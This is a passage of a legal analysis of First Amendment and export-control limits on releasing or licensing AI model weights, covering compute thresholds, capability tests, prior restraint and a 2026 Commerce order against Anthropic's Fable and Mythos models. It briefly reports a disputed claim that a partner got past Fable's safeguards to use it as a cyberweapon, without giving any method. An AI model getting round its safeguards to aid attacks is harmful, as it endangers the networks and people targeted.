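Kimi K2 took about a thirteenth as much computation to train as the Llama model but was generally better at programming. Developers had found better data and training methods in the meantime, and a count of operations measures neither. The formula covers only the initial training, so it understates the total for models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. Even so, Kimi K2's developer could have used 30 times as much training compute and stayed below the threshold.

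California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law covers general-purpose models above that threshold, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. New York's legislature first passed a version that also required computing costs above $100 million, but the final law covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York will begin enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

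California uses the compute threshold to decide which developers must disclose their safety practices and meet related duties. The compute rule would use it to decide which weights people may publish, and a rough proxy is harder to defend for that purpose. California's technology department must also review the definition every year and may recommend updates, the National Law Review reports.

### The compute rule in court

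Under the reasoning in *Corley*, the compute rule is plainly content-neutral. It treats a model that writes sonnets the same way as one that writes malware. Newman found the DMCA neutral even though someone had to examine DeCSS to learn what it did, whereas an official applying the compute rule needs only the developer's training records.

The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Congress had made it illegal to distribute or maintain the video app TikTok in the United States unless it was free of Chinese control. The justices unanimously upheld the law, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They called the law content-neutral because it depended on who controlled the app, and because its main justification was to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. They took it as confirmation that TikTok could not escape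 the law by changing what it showed people. Similarly, a developer could not escape the compute rule by changing what its model tells people, though it could do so by training the model with less compute.

Paradis would apply strict scrutiny anyway, and compares a law aimed at a language model's size to one about image resolution or the tone of music. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park, although the First Amendment fully protects music. Training compute is more like volume than tone, because a limit on it does not favour one message over another.

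A better objection is that the compute rule would fall on a few companies. *Minneapolis Star*, the 1983 case about a tax on newspapers' paper and ink, was partly about this. Minnesota had exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only the largest papers paid, and the Court thought such a tax could be used to punish a few publishers. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to single out one company because of a "special characteristic", namely China's ability to use the app to collect data. The government would have to show that models trained with more than 10^26 operations also have a special characteristic. It could argue that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs. That argument is reasonable for the most advanced models at a given moment, but it weakens as other developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

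Intermediate scrutiny allows laws to be somewhat imprecise. TikTok objected that Congress had ignored other apps that collect as much data, and the justices answered that a government need not address a whole problem at once. So the compute rule would not fail just because it missed a dangerous model the size of Kimi K2.

Harmless models above the threshold are a bigger problem, because a content-neutral law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model after removing nearly all the virology and hacking from its training text. The compute rule would still apply unless the government accepted the removal as an adequate safeguard. If officials accepted only safeguards that no user could fine-tune away, few open releases might qualify. TikTok also faced a condition that was hard to meet. It said its owner could not sell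 in time, and the government did not dispute this, but the Court still described the law as a conditional ban and counted that in the law's favour.

A developer could also propose testing models for dangerous abilities as a narrower alternative. In *TikTok*, the justices contrasted Congress with Massachusetts, which lost a 2014 case about protests outside abortion clinics because it had not seriously considered narrower measures that worked elsewhere. California already requires large developers to disclose how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The government could answer that disclosing a threshold does not prove the tests are reliable, and that the government may choose a cruder rule it can enforce.

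The compute rule would probably survive if Congress had recent evidence linking its threshold to danger. The justices deferred heavily to Congress's predictions in *TikTok* and did not require proof that China had already used the app to obtain Americans' data. But they relied on a detailed record of what the app collected and what Chinese law allowed. The 10^26 threshold dates back at least to an executive order of October 2023, and evidence from then would not be enough to defend it now. A state would also have a weaker claim to deference, because the Court's reasons for deferring included national security and foreign policy, which are mainly federal responsibilities.

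### Why *TikTok* would not justify a ban on Chinese weights

*TikTok* is weaker authority for banning the release of Chinese open-weight models than it may appear, because its main justification does not apply to them. The app sent information about its users to a company under Chinese control. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on her own computer need not send Moonshot AI anything. The government could point to other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes, but it would need separate evidence for them.

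A fear that Chinese models spread propaganda would be a much riskier justification. The government also argued in *TikTok* that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not decide whether that reason was content-based, because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion", and he had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral. If members of Congress talked mostly about how a Chinese model describes Taiwan, a court might apply strict scrutiny even to a law written in terms of compute or security.

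The Chinese developer could not bring a First Amendment challenge if it was acting abroad, because foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights outside the United States. An American website that wanted to distribute the weights could sue, and so could an American who wanted to download them.

### Harm by execution and harm by information

The capability rule's trigger depends on what someone shows or judges a model able to do. "Help with an attack" can mean that a model carries out part of an attack itself or that it tells a person how to carry one out.

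| What the model does | What the person does | How the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw in a hospital's network and breaks in | Names the hospital | Execution |
| Writes malware | Runs it without reading it | Execution |
| Operates a laboratory robot that grows a virus | Supplies the materials | Execution |
| Explains a flaw in the hospital's network | Reads the answer and plans a break-in | Information |
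| Explains how to grow a virus | Reads the answer and does the laboratory work | Information |

*Corley* is a good precedent for the first three rows. The hospital's attacker needs no more knowledge of networks than a DeCSS user needed of encryption. If Congress forbids releasing a model because it can break into computers by itself, the reason is unrelated to anything the model communicates to a person. A court that followed *Corley* and *Green* would therefore apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have a stronger case than it would for the compute rule, because the law would apply only to models with the dangerous ability.

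The last two rows are closer to the recipe that Newman contrasted with DeCSS. A model's answer about how to grow a virus is dangerous because of the information in it, which a person has to read and understand before doing difficult physical work.

A model can cause harm through information, such as by explaining a security flaw, or through execution, such as by running a laboratory. Either kind of harm can occur in a cyberattack or a biological attack, and a capable model may cause both. A law that names only "biological and cyber capabilities" would therefore leave a court to decide which kind of harm the government was trying to prevent.

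### Would a ban on helpful answers be content-based?

The strongest precedent for treating it that way is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 case about training foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two of these groups to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban on such training regulated conduct, but the Court disagreed because the plaintiffs' liability depended on what they said. The law let them share general knowledge with the groups but made it a crime to teach them a specific skill. The capability rule makes the same distinction between a model that explains what a virus is and one that explains how to make a virus more contagious.

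In *TikTok*, the justices cited *Humanitarian Law Project* as an example of a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose. After *City of Austin*, such a law is not always content-based, but a developer could argue that a ban on giving serious help with an attack is. The developer could add that, unlike TikTok, it can escape the rule by changing the information its model gives about viruses. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Corley could have escaped the DMCA by removing the decryption instructions from DeCSS, and the DMCA was still content-neutral.

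The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a government to avoid this problem by classifying the release of weights as conduct rather than speech. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law also covered physical treatments, but Chiles only talked to her clients. Colorado argued that the law regulated treatment and affected her speech only incidentally.

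The Court ruled for Chiles eight to one on March 31, 2026. Gorsuch wrote that a government cannot turn speech into conduct by attaching "mere labels" to it. Colorado had also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let counsellors help a client accept a gay identity but not help the client try to change it. The lower courts had therefore been wrong to apply the most lenient test, and the justices sent the case back. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, a commentary from the technology industry group NetChoice, presents the ruling as a warning to governments that want to regulate online speech as if it were conduct.

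Gorsuch described two situations in which a law may restrict speech along with conduct and avoid strict scrutiny:

- The law restricts speech only because it is an integral part of something unlawful, as when someone offers contraband for sale.
- The law restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag.

The comparison with fires fits a model that breaks into networks, because the government would have the same reason to restrict it even if nobody ever learned anything from it. The comparison does not fit a model that explains virology, since the government's reason for restricting it depends on what people learn from its answers. The exception for contraband is also hard to apply to that model, because the developer of a general-purpose model has no particular crime in mind.

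*Chiles* also weakens the argument that a restriction is acceptable because the speaker can express the same ideas elsewhere. Corley could still publish his article about CSS, which helped to show that Congress was not trying to suppress the subject. Colorado pointed out that Chiles could criticise the law and write papers in favour of the therapy, but this did not save the law, because she still could not express certain views to her clients. If a government defended the capability rule on the ground that biologists can still publish papers, a court might reject that defence for a similar reason.

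But *Chiles* was about a conversation between two people, and it did not mention software. Trevino and Nikolich argue that releasing weights is conduct because of how people use them. That argument rests on more than a label, so *Chiles* does not refute it. The ruling does mean that once a court has accepted that weights are speech, the government cannot reopen the issue by calling their release "deployment" or "proliferation".

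### Replies on the government's behalf

The government could argue that the capability rule restricts a file and not the answers a model gives. Dangerous advice doesn't exist until a user runs the published weights as a program and asks for it. On this view, even a model that explains how to grow a virus is like DeCSS, since both make a computer do something harmful on request.

This reply would also let a state ban a printing machine that produced copies of one forbidden book, on the ground that it was regulating only a machine. A court would ask why the state objected to the machine and would find that it objected to the book. The reply is stronger for a model that can produce millions of different answers, because no single text explains the ban. But the government would still be banning the model because of the few answers it considers dangerous.

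Some users may follow a model's instructions without understanding them. A novice could photograph each stage of an experiment and follow the model's next instruction. *Vartuli* might help the government in such cases, but most developers, unlike AVCO, do not tell people to follow their products blindly. The government would also need evidence that novices succeed this way.

Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* is more useful to the government. She wrote that a content-based law that did not take sides would have been a harder case, in a passage reprinted in the casebook supplement *Chiles v. Salazar* (Barnett and Blackman, 2026). She explained that the Court applies its strictest test when there is a "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot" and has often been more lenient when there isn't. Instructions for making a virus more contagious don't take a side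 in any public debate. A ban on models that can help with "undermining public order" would raise the suspicion Kagan described, but a narrow ban on help with biological weapons probably would not.

Only Justice Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion, and she and Kagan had also joined the majority. Gorsuch treated strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws. He recognised exceptions for a few kinds of speech that governments have long been able to restrict, such as fraud and defamation, but he was reluctant to add more, and noted that Colorado could trace its licensing of counsellors only to 1976. A government could not show a long tradition of restricting AI models. It might do better to argue that dangerous technical secrets have been regulated for longer, but the Court warned against combining several narrow traditions into a broad new one.

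Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a limit on a language model's size, but he writes that existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. He relies on cases that gave governments more room to punish people for distributing instructions. Several of those cases depended on a seller's criminal purpose or close involvement in crime, which the capability rule does not require. After *Chiles*, the opposite ranking is more likely. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the compute rule and to the capability rule's ban on models that carry out attacks, but it would have good reason to apply strict scrutiny to the capability rule's ban on models that explain them.

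### Evidence under strict scrutiny

The government can win under strict scrutiny, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*. Preventing a biological attack that could kill thousands of people is a compelling interest, but the government would have difficulty proving that a release ban is necessary.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed because the state could not show that the games caused children to act violently. To defend the capability rule, the government would want experiments showing that people with the model do better at relevant tasks than people with only textbooks and a search engine. A model's high score on a written virology exam would be weaker evidence, since growing a virus is harder than answering questions about it.

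The government would also have to consider what is already available. If ten open-weight models can explain the same method, banning an eleventh adds little protection. Judge Richey set this point aside in Karn's case, but a court applying strict scrutiny would have to address it.

A developer would propose less restrictive alternatives, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers, or requiring developers to leave the most dangerous research papers out of their training data. The second would also restrict speech, because it limits what a developer may train its model on. The government might answer that a determined attacker can get around screening, and that users can fine-tune the model on the missing papers.

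*Humanitarian Law Project* would help the government less than its result suggests. The Court upheld the ban, deferring to Congress's judgment that even peaceful training could strengthen a terrorist group, but the ban did not cover people speaking independently. A developer that posts weights for everyone is more like an independent speaker.

These problems arise only for the part of the capability rule that covers information. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch wrote that the question is whether a law regulates speech in the case at hand, whatever it does in other cases. So if a statute banned a model that only answers questions, the government could not defend the ban by pointing out that the statute mostly stops automated hacking. Putting the two kinds of harm in separate provisions would be wiser, because if a developer defeated one in court, the other would remain in force.

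### Fair notice

Vagueness is a separate constitutional problem. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it prohibits. A compute rule clearly does this better than a capability rule, because a developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins and keep a running total.

It can be unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers, and a statute may not specify whether the computation used to generate them counts as training. Or suppose a laboratory downloads an open-weight model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so under California's way of counting the new model appears to exceed the threshold, although the laboratory did only 3 per cent of the work. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed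 in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators can solve such problems with more careful definitions.

"Serious help" is much harder to define because it depends on the recipient's skill. An experienced virologist may learn nothing from an answer that a student would find invaluable, while a complete beginner may be unable to use it. New Jersey's phrase "may be used" survived a vagueness challenge partly because a file can program a printer regardless of how skilled the recipient is.

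A model's measured ability also depends on who tests it and how. One team may ask simple questions and find nothing alarming, while another gives the same model a web browser and a hundred attempts and finds that it can break into a server. After release, users may discover a technique that neither team tried. A developer would have a strong vagueness challenge to a law that punished it for an ability nobody could have found at the time.

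The capability rule could avoid most of this by specifying the test. For example, Congress could prohibit the release of a model that, without human help, breaks into at least half of a published set of simulated networks within 24 hours. The developer would know what to measure, and the test result on the day of release would determine whether the release was lawful. A similar test for biology is harder to write because a safe laboratory exercise can only approximate the work needed for a weapon. Publishing the test questions might also reveal which steps matter most.

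The vagueness argument would be of little help to a developer whose model clearly has the forbidden ability. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the terms "training" and "expert advice or assistance" because most of what the plaintiffs planned to do plainly fell within them. Similarly, a company that sold a model for breaking into networks would have trouble arguing that it did not know what "serious help" meant.

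California has large developers set and disclose their own thresholds for dangerous capability, so its law does not need a precise definition. That can work for a disclosure law, but a release ban could not let each company define the offense it could be charged with.

A legislature could combine the triggers by requiring tests only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and banning the release of those that fail. This would spare small developers the cost of testing and allow the release of large harmless models, though it would miss a dangerous model trained with as little compute as Kimi K2. It would not lower the level of scrutiny, because the ban would still depend on what a model can do. If a model failed because of what it told people about viruses, the developer could make the same argument for strict scrutiny as under the capability rule alone.

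## Would a licence to release weights be an unlawful prior restraint?

If the First Amendment covers model weights, requiring a licence before release would probably be unlawful under a system like the one used for encryption in the 1990s, which had vague standards, no firm deadline and no access to a judge. A licence with a published test, a short deadline and quick court review would have a much better chance. If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the government can license them much as it licenses new medicines.

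### Permission first or punishment afterwards

A law aimed at models that can break into hospital networks could make it a crime to release such a model, or to release any large model without an official's approval. Under the first version, a developer confident that its model is harmless could publish it today, and prosecutors would have to prove to a jury that the model was not harmless. Under the second, the developer would commit a crime by publishing before it had approval, even if the model was harmless.

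The second law is harder to defend because an official can stop a release by doing nothing. He also has reason to be cautious, since people will blame him for approving a dangerous model but will rarely notice if he delays a safe one. In a 1975 case about a city theatre that refused to host the musical *Hair*, the Supreme Court wrote that a free society prefers to punish people who abuse free speech "after they break the law than to throttle them and all others beforehand".

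The rule against prior restraints has exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court overturned an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper, but said that the government could stop anyone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

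The argument for restricting release in advance is stronger for weights than for most publications. A newspaper that libels someone can print a correction and pay damages, but a fine does not retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in a 1979 case about a magazine article.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had pieced the design together from public sources, tours of weapons plants and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft to check its accuracy, and officials asked the magazine to leave out the technical parts. When it refused, the government sued under the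 Atomic Energy Act. The Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, even if a private citizen worked it out, and lets the government seek an injunction.

In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, first with a temporary order on March 9, 1979, and then with a preliminary injunction on March 26. Physicists gave sworn statements on both sides. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a state, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no statute had authorised the government to suppress them. He weighed the serious infringement of the magazine's rights if he wrongly silenced it against the risk that wrongly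 allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard argument in September. Three days later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, and his opinion does not bind other judges.

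A government trying to stop the release of a dangerous model would still cite it. The closest parallel is a model that could explain to a novice how to grow a pandemic virus, because that harm would also come through information and would be enormous and irreversible. The Fifth Circuit compared the harm from two possible mistakes in much the same way when it kept Defense Distributed's gun files offline in 2016.

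But *The Progressive* supports an injunction against one release much better than a licence that every developer must obtain. Warren was ruling on a particular article, under a statute about a defined kind of information, and had evidence from both sides within weeks. Nothing like the Atomic Energy Act exists for model weights. The end of the case also shows that suppression works only while nobody else can supply the same thing. An order against a model might last longer than the one against Morland's article, because Hansen could work out the design with time and a library, while a rival needs many chips to train an equivalent model. The order would still become pointless once someone leaked the file or released an equally capable model.

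### Licences for goods and conduct

Governments require advance permission for many things, including new drugs, aircraft and buildings. A newspaper needs a building permit for a new printing plant, and requiring one is not censorship merely because the plant will print news.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court explained which licensing laws can be challenged on their face. The mayor of an Ohio city could refuse permits for newspaper boxes on public pavements more or less as he pleased. The Court let a newspaper bring a facial challenge because of this wide discretion and because the permits were closely connected to expression. It contrasted them with building permits, which officials could occasionally misuse against an unpopular paper but which are poorly suited to routine censorship. Judge Fletcher applied this test to encryption licences in *Bernstein*.

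A licence to release weights falls between a licence for a newspaper box and a permit for a printing plant. People mostly download weights to run them, so the licence resembles product approval. But a developer needs the licence only to offer the file to the public, so the requirement applies at the moment of publication. A law requiring approval before anyone sells, installs or publishes software that can attack networks would look more like ordinary product regulation.

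A licence requirement is easier to defend when it covers private transfers rather than publication. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the government had prosecuted Edler for sending a French firm technical know-how for making missile parts. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because it read the arms export law as covering only technical data closely related to specific weapons. It held that the licence requirement, read that narrowly, was not an unconstitutional prior restraint. A federal judge in San Francisco has to follow that decision. The decision would help the government defend a licence requirement for selling weights privately to a foreign company, but it would help much less with one for posting them online, because Edler had a customer and was not publishing anything.

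### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also dealt with private transfers. It added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by posting the weights online for everyone. The rule would therefore never have tested whether the government can require a licence for open release.

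Two days before companies would have had to comply, the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the Commerce Department's policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was proper. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling its staff how to use their discretion. GAO answered that a policy covering every exporter suspended the licence requirement in practice. The decision also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. The law firm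 Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

That uncertainty ended, at least for new exports, on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the rule, states that the bureau never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the bureau removed entry 4E091, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed a companion provision covering some weights made abroad. Some accounts date the rescission earlier. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review gives May 2025, when the rescission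 was only announced.

### The published exclusion

The published exclusion, in section 734.7 of the export regulations, still applies to models. It covers unclassified software and technology released to the public without restrictions on further sharing. Posting a file on an open website is normally enough, and the author does not need permission first. A developer that gives its weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to share the file would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

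Commerce can narrow the exclusion, as it has for encryption software and printable gun files, and no court appears to have held that the Constitution requires the exclusion for weights. If Commerce wrote a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, anyone posting them would need a licence, and a developer could bring much the same case as Bernstein did.

A Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion offered Anthropic a plausible way out of the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic let the public use Fable without releasing its weights. The same essay argues that users never saw the model's weights, architecture or source code. If so, letting people use the model did not publish it.

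### The order to Anthropic

The order of June 12 also required a licence, but for access to hosted models rather than for publishing weights. It still shows how freely officials can use export licensing against a single company.

The order came in an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and cited two legal grounds:

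- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick did not rely on entry 4E091, although it was still in the regulations that day. It would not have helped him much, because it controlled the transfer of weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

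The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and could make it work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that Commerce's letter gave no details of the concern.

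On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Courts worry that officials who control permission to speak will use that power to bargain for commitments like these.

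### Did Commerce have the power?

Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. Export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. The government could also argue that access to a model is nearly as good as having its weights, because a foreign laboratory with access can distil the model. Mayer Brown added that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

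The arguments against the order are stronger. Someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, and the model stays on the company's servers. Commerce's export bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no software or technology. The distillation argument has a similar problem. Harvard Law Review points out that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it.

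The order's breadth was another weakness. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter also cut off Canadians and Germans. If Commerce was worried about certain dangerous answers, it would have needed to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

The November 2026 rule does not settle the question. It restricts sending advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, although the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But chips are physical goods that leave the country, so Commerce has a firmer basis for controlling their use than for controlling who may query a model in an American data centre.

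None of these objections would protect a company that sent controlled weights to a foreign customer. Weights are the clearest example of technology in the dispute, as Rozenshtein says, and sending them abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could rely on the exclusion for published material for as long as Commerce keeps it. If Commerce removed the exclusion, the developer could rely only on the Constitution.

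### Getting before a judge

No court appears to have ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the President's emergency economic powers. That limit comes from a different statute, and Lutnick had not relied on those powers.

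Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. A court need not accept that argument if the government remains free to do the same thing again. The encryption cases lost momentum in a similar way when Commerce relaxed its rules in 2000.

Legion faced a more basic obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to ask judges to overturn agency decisions. A challenger can still claim that an agency went entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

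Courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to stop them from hearing constitutional claims unless it said so clearly. In Karn's case, Congress had barred judges from reviewing the decision to list his disk as a munition, but Judge Richey still heard his First Amendment claim. A developer that needed an export licence to publish weights could therefore challenge the licensing system under the First Amendment. It probably could not ask a judge to decide whether officials had misjudged its model.

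The *Bernstein* panel objected to encryption licences partly because no court could review a refusal. If Commerce used its present export powers to license open releases, the scheme would have the same defect, and its standard would again rest on broad national security and foreign policy interests. *Bernstein* is not binding, but almost all of its reasoning would apply to such a scheme if a court accepted that publishing weights is closely enough connected to expression. The university laboratory described earlier could show that connection more easily than a company releasing a chatbot. The government's best reply would be Judge Nelson's dissent, since most people who download weights want to use them.

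### What a lawful licence would need

Congress would do better to write a new statute. The safeguards the statute needed would depend on what officials had to judge. The Supreme Court designed the *Freedman* safeguards for a censor who decided whether the public could see a film. It required less for adult bookshop licences in a 2004 case from Littleton, Colorado, where the city's criteria were simple and objective, such as whether the applicant was under age. The Court held that ordinary court procedures were enough as long as judges decided promptly. Permits for events in a public park need even fewer safeguards, but in 2002 the Court still insisted on adequate standards and effective court review.

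| What officials would decide | Closest comparison | Safeguards a court would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer has filed its training records and test results | Park permits and bookshop licences | Clear criteria and prompt court review |
| Whether the model can break into networks by itself | None of these cases fits well | Clear criteria, a deadline and prompt court review, and perhaps all the *Freedman* safeguards |
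| Whether the model's answers tell people too much about viruses | Film censorship | All the *Freedman* safeguards, with the government going to court to justify a ban |

The last row would be the hardest to defend. An official who reads a model's answers and decides whether the public may have them is doing something close to a film censor's job. Procedural safeguards alone would not be enough to uphold that part of the law, which might also have to pass strict scrutiny.

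Suppose Congress requires approval before anyone releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency must approve the release unless the model fails a test like the one suggested earlier, by breaking into at least half of a set of simulated networks. That is far more definite than asking whether a release would harm national security. For the deadlines, Congress could borrow from a 1971 case on imported obscene pictures, in which the Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. The schedule might look like this:

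1. On day 0, the developer submits the weights and its own test results.
2. By day 30, the agency finishes its tests. If it has not refused approval by then, the developer may publish.
3. By day 44, an agency that has refused approval must ask a court to forbid the release. If it does not, the developer may publish.
4. By day 104, the court decides, and the agency has to prove that the model failed the test.

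The government would object that a missed deadline could put a catastrophic model online for good. To address this, Congress could let the agency ask for a temporary order if it had early evidence of danger, as the government did in *The Progressive*. The statute could also keep the exact networks in the test confidential while disclosing the pass mark and the kinds of network used. A judge could examine the exact networks in private, as Judge Warren did with classified evidence about the bomb.

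The developer would have its own complaint about a 104-day wait, because rivals release new models every few weeks. It could shorten the delay by submitting a nearly finished version, but further training might change the test results. If the agency showed that its tests took that long, a court would probably tolerate a longer review than it would for a film, which an official can watch in an afternoon. It would be less tolerant of delays that arose because Congress had not paid for enough testers.

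Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The process above would come close to that, but it would still require every developer above the threshold to ask permission.

Congress could avoid much of the prior restraint problem by making approval optional. It would ban the release of any model that fails the test, punish violations afterwards, and promise not to prosecute a developer that had obtained clearance first. A developer confident that its model would pass could release it without asking. But a reckless developer could do the same, and no penalty would get the weights back.

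## Can the government require developers to secure weights they have not released?

The government can probably require a developer to guard secret weights against theft, even if courts treat weights as speech, because the developer can still publish the weights and say whatever else it likes. A free speech problem arises if the law counts deliberate publication as a security failure. Another arises if a stranger wants to repost stolen weights.

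### Storing and publishing

Early cinemas used film made of cellulose nitrate, which burns fiercely, so fire codes set rules for storing it. The First Amendment covers films, but a cinema that had to keep its reels in a fireproof vault could still show all of them. Similarly, a developer required to secure its weights could still publish them. If a company finishes training a model in January and posts the weights online in March, the duty applies only until March.

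The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution there. The Court held that the closure did not call for First Amendment scrutiny, because the law was aimed at prostitution and had nothing to do with selling books. It left room to challenge laws that single out people engaged in expression. A developer might therefore object that a weight-security law applies only to AI companies, much as Minnesota's tax on paper and ink fell on newspapers. But that tax made publishing more expensive, whereas a duty to secure unpublished weights ends when the developer publishes them.

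The code cases would not help the developer much either, because Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to post something. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer would have to show that the law burdens an expressive use of its weights, but a company that keeps them on a locked server is not communicating them to anyone. Trevino and Nikolich's point about theft supports a security duty much better than it supports their claim that weights are not speech.

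A security duty makes it harder for an employee to publish her employer's weights. But she has no general right to give away the company's secret files, and she can report a danger without taking them. California and Illinois both provide for reports from employees who work on serious risks.

### What three states require

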